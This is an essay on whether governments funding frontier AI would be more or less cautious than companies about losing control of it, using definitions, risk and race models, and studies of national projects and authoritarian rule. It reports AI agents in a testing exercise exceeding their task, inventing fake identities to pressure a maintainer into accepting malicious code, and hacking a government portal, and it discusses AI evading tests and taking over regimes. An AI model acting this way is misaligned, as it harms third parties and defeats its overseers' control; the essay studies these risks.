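# Do governments that fund AI care more or less than companies about losing control of it?

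## What does it mean for a funder to care about losing control of AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of it today, using money from investors and sales. Some governments already buy access to models, award research grants, own shares in AI companies or run their own laboratories. A state funder is a government body that pays for AI in any of these ways. If commercial returns stopped covering the cost of larger systems, state funders could pay much of it instead, and the people who decide how fast to build and how much to test would then answer to a ministry, an army or a ruling party.

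Whether government funding would make AI developers more careful depends on what governments fear. They have many fears about AI, including job losses, terrorism and falling behind a rival. Loss of control is a narrower worry, and officials often use "control" to mean something else.

### Loss of control

The closest thing to an agreed definition of loss of control comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for it, including China but not the United States. Under this definition, people have lost control of a general-purpose AI system when it runs without anybody controlling it, and winning that control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". In other words, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they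 cannot correct or stop it. A chatbot that insults a customer does not meet this definition, because its owner can take it offline.

Losing control of an AI system requires three things, on their account. The system must be capable of undermining human oversight. It must have some propensity to do so, which is more likely when it is poorly aligned, meaning that its aims and behavior are a poor match for what its developers or users intend. And people must have deployed it in a setting that gives it the access and permissions to do harm. A funder has some influence over all three, and most directly over where the system is deployed.

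Other definitions are looser. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. By that standard, anyone who buys a somewhat unpredictable model has already lost control, so the term no longer separates careful funders from careless ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts cases in which people passively cede control to machines, a problem that Bengio and colleagues mostly leave to another chapter. Another advantage of the narrow definition is that it distinguishes "extremely costly" from "impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on that distinction. The distinction also matters for funders because a state, unlike a company, could order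 data centers across a country to shut down.

A small incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows the kind of behavior at issue. AISI is a government body that tests frontier models, including AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026 on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, created fake identities, and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, or told it not to. The maintainer refused the code. A security alert went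 off on the morning of July 28, and staff ended every run within an hour.

AISI therefore did not lose control in the sense defined above. But the unsanctioned activity had started on July 25, three days before staff found it, and they found it through general network security because AISI had no live monitoring of the exercise. AISI itself says the margin was narrow in several cases. Governments have also been targets. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files. Bengio and colleagues had written in February that such behavior appeared only in rudimentary forms in the laboratory. That judgment is now out of date, but they also wrote that nothing yet amounts to full loss of control, which is still true.

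### Three meanings of "control"

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group can control a situation in which another group has lost control. Officials who talk about controlling AI may mean any of three things.

Technical control means that the system obeys its operators and that they can monitor and correct it, an ability called controllability. Loss of control is the failure of technical control. Sovereign control means that no vendor or enemy can switch off or alter the system. Content control means that the system's output stays within a political line. A government can have any one of these kinds of control without the others. For example, a model that always gives the approved account of history may still resist shutdown, and a model that fully obeys its operators may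 be operated by a company in another country.

US defense policy in 2026 shows strong concern for sovereign control but weak concern for technical control. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He told commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The strategy doesn't define alignment or limit how imperfect it may be. But it does require the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and it gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services.

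The department then fell out with one of its vendors, the AI company Anthropic, over its "red lines" for military use. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's services, and Hegseth labeled the company a "supply chain risk". The government argued in court that Anthropic might disable its model or change the model's behavior during a military operation if the company felt that someone had crossed those lines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that it has no "kill switch" and cannot even see its models once the Pentagon deploys them. If so, the department already had a good deal of sovereign control over the copies it was running, but it lacked trust in the supplier. The government's lawyer suggested roughly this lack of trust to the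 judges in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Sovereign control can also interfere with technical control. A developer that cannot see its model at work cannot notice or fix the model's misbehavior, so the operators have to do both themselves.

China is the clearest example of content control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that politically sensitive content had been the main driver of the country's binding AI rules up to October 2025. Loss of control appeared instead in the nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under China's internet regulator released in September 2025. The framework recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Its nonbinding status does not necessarily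 mean China is indifferent to losing control, because Sheehan and Singer expect the country to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

The US government also has requirements for what models write. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that in October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers standard contract language to enforce the administration's mandatory "ideological neutrality" principles for language models. The administration describes these principles as a demand for truthfulness, but they still restrict what a model may write, and a model could fully comply with them while being impossible to stop.

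Content control serves political control, which is a ruler's or ruling party's hold over its officials, army and public. An AI system can be under technical control and still threaten political control. For example, an autocrat might have good reason to fear a system that does exactly what its operators want if those operators are disloyal generals.

### The kinds of state funder

"The government" that pays for AI is usually several bodies with different jobs.

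A military customer buys models to use them, and wants them soon. Under Hegseth's memo, a main purchasing criterion is whether a vendor can get its newest model to the troops within 30 days of public release. The Pentagon office in charge of that timetable is now called the Super Intelligence Office, after a rebrand that Trump ordered (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

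An industrial-policy fund pays to make a domestic industry grow. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists the usual means: subsidies, research grants, and priority access to chips, energy and public computing power. It also lists favorable rules and loopholes, so such a funder may be paying companies while loosening their obligations.

A sovereign wealth fund invests a country's savings. Unless its government tells it otherwise, it wants a good return, like any shareholder, and would worry about loss of control mainly as a threat to the value of its stake. A state laboratory builds or runs AI systems itself, so its staff would be among the first to see one misbehave and to be blamed for it. A public safety institute such as AISI spends its budget looking for risks from AI.

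These bodies can disagree within one country because their chiefs earn promotion for different things and see different information. Offices within the same department can disagree too. The Pentagon has had an office for the responsible use of AI since 2022. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its 10 authorized posts as of February 2026, according to an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Even a body created to deal with AI risks may not be cautious enough. AISI exists to find dangerous behavior, yet it left its agents on the open internet because it had judged the risk acceptable with weaker models and, by its own admission, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

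### Grading the evidence

Since talk is cheap, it helps to grade evidence of concern by what it cost the government concerned. From weakest to strongest:

1. Statements. A speech or a non-binding framework costs almost nothing, and its authors may mean it for foreign ears. Sheehan and Singer had to work out whom Framework 2.0 was for. They settled on a mainly domestic audience, partly because its publishers launched it at a Chinese cybersecurity event and not at the United Nations a week later.
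2. Rules for others. A government that makes companies test their models has done more than talk, but the companies bear most of the cost.
3. Rules for oneself. These restrict the government's own freedom of action, provided that officials follow them. Pentagon officials told the GAO that their AI weapons and projects do not always closely adhere to the department's own guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.
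4. Money spent. Salaries for safety staff, test sites and monitoring all count. Seven empty posts out of 10 count the other way.
5. Advantages given up. A government might delay a useful system, refuse to field it, or switch it off. AISI did this on a small scale when it stopped all related evaluations and cut off its own staff from the most capable models.

Spending money and forgoing advantages are costly evidence of concern, meaning that the actor gave up something for it, such as money, speed or freedom of action. Rules that an actor sets for itself also count when officials follow them despite some inconvenience.

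Evidence of concern has to be graded separately for each meaning of control. The US government gave up a supplier its agencies were using when it dropped Anthropic, which belongs at the top of the scale, even though the move may have been partly a bargaining tactic and other vendors were available. This is strong evidence of concern about sovereign control, but almost no evidence of how much the government worries that a model will stop obeying its operators.

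Secrecy is a harder problem, because even when outsiders find no evidence that a military funder has spent money on safety, it may have spent a good deal without disclosing it. Hegseth's memo has a classified annex, and Vincent reports that experts want the Super Intelligence Office to publish more, as its predecessor did.

### Statements and conduct

Companies train and deploy frontier models, so they leave a record of incidents, delays and skipped tests. Most governments have no such record, good or bad, because they haven't built anything that could go wrong. Comparing a head of state's warning about runaway AI with a company's latest accident therefore favors the head of state.

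A fair comparison sets governments' statements and rules beside those of companies. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, though most such measures are voluntary. Chin and colleagues find loss of control, or something close to it, in the safety policies of Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. The companies wrote these rules for themselves, while China's Framework 2.0 is advice from officials to others, so the companies have gone further, at least on paper. In both cases, it is unclear what anyone will do when following the rules becomes expensive.

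Funding AI could also weaken a government's caution. Bengio and colleagues attribute decisions to deploy AI to economic incentives, strategic pressure and the expectation that early adopters gain a lasting advantage. A government that urges caution without owning a model feels little of these pressures, but it would feel much more if it owned one that was competing with a rival's. Its earlier speeches are therefore poor evidence of what it would do then.

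### Two opposed theses

The first thesis is that state funders care more than companies do about losing control of AI. Governments depend on control, especially authoritarian ones. A ruling party that loses control of an AI system may lose the country, which is a greater loss than the bankruptcy a company risks. A party that doesn't tolerate independent newspapers or generals won't tolerate an independent machine either, and would accept slower or weaker AI if that meant it could stop it. State funding would also free developers from the pressure to release a product before their competitors.

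The opposite thesis is that state funders have a higher accepted risk, which is the highest probability of disaster at which an actor would still go ahead. A government has rivals that could defeat it in war, and it fears falling behind them more than it fears the AI. Secrecy hides mistakes from outsiders who might object, and armed forces are used to dangerous equipment and to losses. On this view, rulers value control, but they pursue it by demanding obedient vendors and acceptable output, and they accept the risk that the system itself will stop obeying anyone.

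## Do a government's incentives make it more cautious than a company, or less?

Both theses are claims about accepted risk, and a simple model shows what would make each of them true.

### A model of accepted risk

Suppose a company or a state must decide whether to build and deploy a more powerful AI system. If it goes ahead and keeps control, it gains a benefit, B. If it goes ahead and loses control, which happens with probability p, it suffers a loss, L. If it holds back, it suffers a different loss, C, because a rival deploys such a system first.

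On average, going ahead is worth (1 − p)B − pL, and holding back is worth −C. An actor that wants the best average outcome therefore goes ahead when

p < (B + C) / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the highest risk the actor would accept. It falls as the possible loss grows and rises with fear of the rival. This limit reaches 100% once C is as large as L, and the actor would then go ahead unless disaster were certain.

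The numbers below are invented, and serve only as an illustration.

| Actor | B | C | L | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 10 | 2 | 20 | 40% |
| State with no feared rival | 10 | 2 | 200 | 5.7% |
| The same state with a feared rival | 10 | 100 | 200 | 52% |
| The same state under an enforceable joint halt | 10 | 0 | 200 | 4.8% |

The company's L is small because it can lose only what it owns, however large the disaster. The state has ten times as much to lose, and when it fears no rival it accepts about a seventh of the risk the company does. Fear of a rival raises the state's accepted risk ninefold, to more than the company's. With these numbers, the state becomes less careful than the company once C passes 74, meaning the state thinks a rival's victory would be more than 37% as bad as losing control of its own AI.

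### What the model leaves out

In the model, an actor that holds back is safe from disaster, but in reality the rival might lose control too, and the harm might be global. Suppose the state that doesn't fear its rival's victory expects the rival to go ahead anyway, with a 20% chance of a disaster that means a loss of 200 for everyone. The state's average loss from holding back is now about 42 instead of 2, and the highest risk it will accept rises from 5.7% to 25%. It minds the rival's victory no more than before, but believing that the rival is careless is enough to make it hurry.

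*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players racing to deploy an AI, where a disaster ruins both of them whoever causes it. Each player expects the same loss from disaster whether it deploys or waits, so even an enormous loss deters neither of them. But a larger loss makes deployment worse for the players, so there are more situations in which they deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls these the "suicide region".

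If Tan is right, the first thesis loses its main support, which was that a large L would make states careful. However, the result assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy regardless. L no longer cancels if one player's restraint makes the other likelier to hold back, or if racing itself makes a disaster more likely. Racing probably does make a disaster more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for alignment work and draw money away from safety research. Being in a hurry would then increase both the risk an actor accepts and the risk it faces.

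The model also treats a state as one person, but officials make the decision, and their losses differ from the nation's. A minister may lose office if the country falls behind, while a successor may take the blame for a later disaster. Officials may also have more to gain than the nation does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) discusses artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It points out that the few people in control of such a system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, which would make a coup easier. For those people, B could be far larger than it is for the public.

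A company can lose only what it owns, but its founders could lose their lives. Some founders may take that into account, which can make companies more careful than the model implies.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

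A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity equals the accepted risk in the first model, because counting B as 1 and the loss L as 0 gives e = (B + C)/(B + L). Enmity is therefore 0.057 for the state with no feared rival and 0.52 for the frightened state.

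Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team would gain by changing its safety level alone. For two teams and μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 19% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 23% | 42% |

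More enmity increases the danger and, more surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team without that knowledge has an even chance of winning, and a small cut in safety improves its odds too little to be worth the risk. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take the risk. When both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts its own safety until the runner-up would gain nothing by taking risks to overtake it. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes full precautions when its lead is long and none when the teams are level.

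The effect has exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for each team to know both teams' capabilities than to know only its own. The model also leaves out negotiation, inspection and sabotage, all of which states can use.

Still, the model can help us think about what happens when a government takes over from companies, because that changes both the number of teams and the enmity between them. Take five teams with enmity 0.5 that all know one another's capabilities. The formulas give a 45% chance of disaster. Merging them into two teams reduces it to 23%. But if the two teams are national projects and enmity doubles to 1, the chance is 42%, almost as high as with five teams.

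Government secrecy might help by keeping teams ignorant of each other's progress, although Armstrong and colleagues warn that it can make trust harder to build. Secrecy may also fail to help if states form false beliefs about their rivals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the mere belief that an adversary is months from a breakthrough can destabilize international order, because rivals act on rumors. A state that wrongly believes its rival is equally advanced would behave as recklessly as if the belief were true.

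### Who pays for a disaster

The simplest argument for government-led AI is that a state has to live with harms that a company can pass on to others. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) gives this as a reason why corporate projects may be less safe than national ones. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) also says that companies pass many risks from AI on to everyone else, but he accepts that they have strong incentives to reduce some of them.

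This is the difference between an L of 20 and an L of 200, and it is an advantage for the state only while C stays low. A state also imposes some of the harm on other countries. If the rest of the world stood to lose another 1,800, someone who counted everyone's losses would accept only a risk below 1%, while the state in the example accepts 5.7% even with no rival. Tan reaches a similar conclusion with two players, where even a player that counts its own ruin in full deploys too early because it ignores the other's.

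Liability might also raise a company's L without a government project. Tan proposes making developers liable for the whole harm, including the other player's. A company that expected to pay 200 would be as careful as the state with no feared rival. But a company worth 20 cannot pay 200. Tan acknowledges that nobody would collect anything after human extinction, but expects liability to deter companies anyway, because the same alignment failures would cause both small disasters and existential ones. That seems plausible for wealthy companies, but less so for a startup that will fail unless it deploys.

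### National projects

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would be running one by 2027 or 2028, probably through something like defense contracts with companies that had agreed, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts. Besides safety, his reasons are that he thinks no private company can protect its models from Chinese spies and no chief executive should have sole command of such a powerful weapon.

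On loss of control, he argues that AI companies are startups with commercial incentives, and that competition could push them to rush through the most dangerous period. A single project with a secure lead could "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. The race model supports this, since a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a safety level of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives full safety. Pooling chips and preventing theft would both lengthen the lead.

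A lead over China allows for more caution only if officials are willing to give some of it up. Aschenbrenner imagines officials who see warning signs in their alignment tests, consider delaying the next training run by three months, and then hear that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He expects the government to be late and clumsy, and he isn't confident that a government project would handle this competently, but he thinks the startups would be worse.

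*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, is less sure that a government project would be more cautious. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The paper agrees that a single Western project would reduce racing among Western developers, but argues that it might prompt China to speed up or try harder to steal the model. If the US government had created the project to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment could be politically harder, even with a longer lead. A single project would also lose some benefits of competition, such as companies examining each other's systems and publishing safety research to look responsible.

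Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It thinks centralizing would not make loss of control much less likely. This is an argued guess, which Forethought itself calls very uncertain, but it does identify the weak point in Aschenbrenner's case, which is that the fear that persuades a government to pay for the project also makes it accept more risk.

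Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of losing control as "high" for both a US national project and lightly regulated private development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, and they regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. Given that view, they would probably rate any developer's risk as high, so their ratings are little help in judging whether a government would be somewhat better or worse than a company.

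Another proposal is a project that the United States would lead but share with allied democracies and private companies. Belfield ranks it first for safety, ahead of a national project and then a private one. He considers it the least likely of the three to provoke a race and the national project the most likely, but the shared project would be the hardest to set up. His model is the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share costs and supply parts, and he admits that the program is notorious for delays and overspending.

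These rankings are Belfield's own judgments, but there is good reason to expect several governments to be more cautious than one. If each partner can veto a training run, the most cautious partner sets the limit. A coalition of the frightened state and the state with no feared rival would stop at 5.7%, not 52%. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. The veto would not restrain the leading partner if it could build the system alone, which is one reason allies' control of much of the chip supply matters. China would remain outside the project, since Belfield considers a joint effort with it neither feasible nor desirable. A pooled Western effort might well frighten Beijing more than a purely American one.

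### Halts and sabotage

Unlike companies, states can negotiate an enforceable halt with a rival state or threaten to wreck its project. Both options would work by reducing C.

Katzke and Futerman begin with a case in which racing looks rational. The United States is about to build superintelligence, and its leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of it. They think that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. They consider those two outcomes equally bad, so they go ahead. In the first model, with L at 200, C is 20% of that, or 40. The accepted risk is then 24%, well above the 10% the leaders think they face.

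Katzke and Futerman object that C and p do not move independently. C is huge only if superintelligence would give a rival a decisive military advantage. That would probably take an extremely fast jump in capability, which would leave developers little time to find new methods of control. Anyone who argues for racing because C is huge must therefore also accept a higher p. This doesn't show that p exceeds the accepted risk, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. But it does undermine any case for racing that assumes both a decisive weapon and a modest risk.

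They conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state does best by matching the other's choice, so it will show restraint if it is sure the other will too.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is so. In its game, two states either race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, or pause and take full precautions. If both think losing control would be bad enough, both pause. If they are nearly level and fear defeat more than losing control, both race. Under some conditions the leader pauses while the weaker state gambles on catching up, and under others they face Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. The 15% is a judgment based on surveys of researchers. It falls between the first model's 5.7%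 and 52%, so a state facing that risk would hold back or go ahead depending on how much it feared its rival.

Roussel and colleagues find that the prospect of a bad enough catastrophe deters states, and Tan finds that it doesn't. The results differ because restraint can achieve more in Roussel and colleagues' game, where a leader that pauses may still win safely and a state's choice affects how likely the catastrophe is. In Tan's game, the rival deploys whatever the other player does. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are becoming more likely to pause because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Much of their support for this comes from open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what a government would do.

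Verifying what the other side is doing is difficult. Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but that was more plausible in 2024. Armies now want the newest commercial models within weeks of release, and the next, more capable model is both a product and a military asset. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

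"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that a state that saw a rival closing in on superintelligence would spy on the project, then tamper with its training runs, then attack its data centers, first by hacking and as a last resort with missiles. Knowing this, no state would expect to finish such a project. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat of sabotage would also be a reason not to start a national project modeled on the Manhattan Project, because satellites could easily find it.

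In the first model, if a state is 90% sure it can stop its rival's project, C falls from 100 to 10 and the risk it accepts falls from 52% to 9.5%. The state also expects less benefit from its own project if that project might be attacked. So a credible threat of sabotage could make even a frightened state fairly careful. Barnett and Scher doubt that the standoff would be stable, because each side must be able to see the other's progress and sabotage its project. They rate the standoff's risk of loss of control as medium but its risk of war as high.

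If neither a treaty nor sabotage is available, Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivalry to prevail. Citing the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", they think officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. They would prefer a limit close to three in a million, which the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A state with a B of 10 and a C of 2 would have to put L at about 4 million to be that careful.

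At a Harvard debate described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* (2026), students on the government's side argued that falling behind technologically is the most dangerous risk of all. Anyone who believes this literally thinks falling behind is worse than losing control of AI, and should accept any risk of losing control to avoid it. The organizers had assigned the students their sides, so the debate shows that the argument is in circulation but not who believes it.

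### If nobody can control the winner's AI

Aguirre argues that a government that won the race to AGI would be unable to use what it had built, whereas almost everyone else in this debate assumes that the winner could. He expects AGI to "absorb and seek power rather than grant it", because he thinks no human institution could reliably control a system that was more capable than people and acted on its own. He also has no doubt that some military leaders privately ask only how to get the technology first, but he gives no evidence for this.

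If Aguirre is right, p is close to 100% and no state in the table should go ahead. But it isn't enough for one government to believe him. Suppose the frightened state concludes that anyone who builds AGI, itself included, has a 90% chance of losing control, and that its rival will build AGI regardless. Its expected loss from holding back is then 190, because it would also suffer if the rival lost control. Its accepted risk is 95%, above the 90% it expects, so it still goes ahead for a 10% chance of winning safely. Aguirre's argument would stop the race only if both governments accepted it and each knew that the other had, or if one could stop the other by force.

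Governments may also be slow to accept that they could lose control of a superintelligence, since experts disagree about how hard it would be to control, and existing AI gives its users power. An army that has bought several generations of models that were useful and mostly followed instructions has some reason to expect the same of the next one. That experience is poor evidence about a system far more capable than the people supervising it, but a government can't safely build such a system to get better evidence.

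## Why might an authoritarian government refuse AI it cannot control?

In an authoritarian state, one person or a small group may decide whether to go ahead with a powerful AI system, and they may fear losing power most. That would give them a reason to be careful with AI even if they fear no foreign rival.

### The argument from survival

The argument is that a ruler's first aim is to stay in power, and people who command force, money or followers of their own threaten that aim. A capable AI system that doesn't reliably obey would be another such center of power. The ruler will therefore restrain it by keeping it away from weapons and communications, settling for a weaker system, or refusing to build it.

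The first two steps are hard to dispute. Autocrats have long rotated their commanders and set one security service to watch another, and China's army, the PLA, belongs to the ruling party rather than the state. The third step is newer. According to Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future?*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warns in his book *Nexus* (2024) that a total surveillance system would have so much power that it could sometimes act against the autocrat who built it. Elsewhere Harari says that algorithms could take over an authoritarian regime far more easily than a democratic one, once the people at the top trusted them enough. He thinks this is much more likely than a robot rebellion. To steer a dictatorship, an AI system might only need to control what one person reads, whereas in a democracy it would have to get past a legislature, courts and a press.

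The fourth step follows from how much a dictator can lose, since a deposed dictator may lose liberty or life. Dictators also tend to expect to stay in office for a long time, so they can't count on a successor taking the blame for a disaster. In the model of accepted risk, their loss, L, is therefore very large, which keeps the risk they accept low.

Authoritarian rulers will refuse AI they cannot control only if they believe it can disobey and hear about it when it does. They must also fear it more than foreign enemies or disloyal people.

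### What rulers believe and hear

In *Why technology favors tyranny* (2018), Harari argued that people should fear AI "because it will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". A dictator could take this as a reason to want AI rather than worry about controlling it. AI agents have since deceived people without being told to, as in the AISI exercise in July 2026, so Harari's earlier view is now much harder to defend. But a ruler who has only seen demonstrations in which the system obeyed may still believe it.

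An authoritarian government may find it even harder to hear bad news about its AI. Suppose engineers at a state laboratory find that an AI system has been evading their tests. Their report has to pass through a director who promised results and a minister who appointed the director. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, offers a theoretical model of why such news might never reach the dictator. In its account, repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises the stakes of losing power. The dictator then cares more about subordinates' loyalty and less about their competence, which makes a wrong decision more likely and can leave even a rational dictator in an information bubble.

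This seriously weakens the survival argument, because the large L that lowers the risk a ruler will accept also makes the ruler worse at estimating p, the chance of disaster. A ruler who would accept a risk of at most 5.7% will still go ahead with a system that has a 20% chance of disaster if every report puts the chance at 2%.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies. Algorithms are biased in both democracies and autocracies, but people in democracies can see the bias more easily and push back. For example, a racial group harmed by biased hiring software can protest with some chance of success. Farrell and colleagues expect much of the bias in an autocracy to be invisible, especially to top decision-makers.

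Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describe how errors enter the data that leaders rely on. Local officials know which numbers their superiors want, so they underreport incidents when leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. Vendors overstate how reliable their products are. The software turns these distortions into what looks like hard data, and leaders are tempted to "mistake measurement for knowledge". These examples concern the surveillance of people, but many of the same officials and vendors would also report on the safety of AI systems.

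Autocrats have some ways to uncover failures that officials hide. They can send one agency to inspect another, jail a director who conceals a failure, and pay informers, as they already do to learn of plots. But an informer who can uncover a military plot can't tell whether a model is misaligned. That takes engineers who feel free to report that an expensive project has gone wrong, and a director threatened with jail may just hide failures better. Companies and democratic governments hide bad news too, but auditors, journalists and courts uncover some of it. For example, an audit revealed the seven empty posts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI office.

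### Machines that don't defect

A ruler who understands the danger of losing control of AI might still decide that people are more dangerous. Unlike machines, people may plot coups out of ambition or refuse to fire on a crowd because they recognize their neighbors in it.

Roff (2016), in a post on the political science blog *Duck of Minerva*, makes this case for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Roff starts from a theory by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that leaders survive by rewarding a "winning coalition", the supporters they can't do without. A ruler who depends on violence must keep the people who carry it out happy, and those people are corruptible and fickle. If the ruler could connect autonomous weapons to systems that track people's faces, movements and online activity, the ruler would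 no longer have to buy the enforcers' loyalty, and could frighten the rest of the coalition into obeying instead of paying it.

One objection to Roff's argument is that every ruler needs a bureaucracy, and bureaucrats expect rewards. Roff replies that all past systems of terror relied on people, so we can learn little from them about one that doesn't. Another objection is that terror rarely works for long. Roff grants that people might rise up, but thinks some regimes could survive through automated violence, depending on their resources, foreign aid and technology. Roff also thinks others would then want to copy them.

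The ruler could benefit without full automation. A commenter on Roff's post pointed out that riot-control robots with remote human operators would already reduce the number of loyalists a regime needs. There could be few operators, digital records would make them easier to supervise, and a handful of armed loyalists could manage many unarmed operators in one place.

Iran shows why a government might want AI it can control. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that AI-driven cameras failed to stop women from defying the hijab rules, or to keep millions of people off the streets in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. A government in that position needs people willing to shoot, and may not be sure it can find enough of them at home next time.

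In the model of accepted risk, disloyal people increase C, the expected harm from holding back, just as foreign rivals do. The state with no feared rival had a C of 2 and an accepted risk of 5.7%. If its ruler faces a 10% chance of a coup that obedient machines would prevent, and thinks a coup would be as bad as losing control of AI, C rises to 22 and the accepted risk to 15%.

Democracies want AI weapons too. In *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz warned that looking only at wealthy democracies might miss important trends. His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) finds that nearly every type of regime has a motive to want them. Democracies can reduce the risk to their soldiers and the burden of war on the population. Autocracies "do not trust their people in the first place", so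 handing some military decisions to algorithms naturally appeals to them.

Roff and Horowitz were both thinking of machines much simpler than today's frontier models. Horowitz's article is about narrow AI, which does deliberately constrained tasks, and Roff assumes that an autonomous weapon would never stop supporting a policy. That assumption is reasonable for a drone that matches faces to a list, but much less so for an agent that can plan, write code and invent false identities. A ruler could therefore follow both arguments for a while by replacing unreliable soldiers with simple weapons and keeping frontier AI out of those weapons. But Roff's commenter expected that more general systems might eventually replace security forces altogether. A ruler who wanted that would have to rely on the kind of AI that, according to the survival argument, a ruler should refuse.

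A machine that never defects may still obey the wrong person. During a banking scandal in China's Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a threat to the regime's legitimacy, because it showed that officials could manipulate the system for their own convenience. Replacing soldiers with machines leaves a ruler with fewer people to fear but makes each of them more dangerous. If the health code system had controlled armed robots, the few people with access to it might have been able to stage a coup that would once have taken a division of troops.

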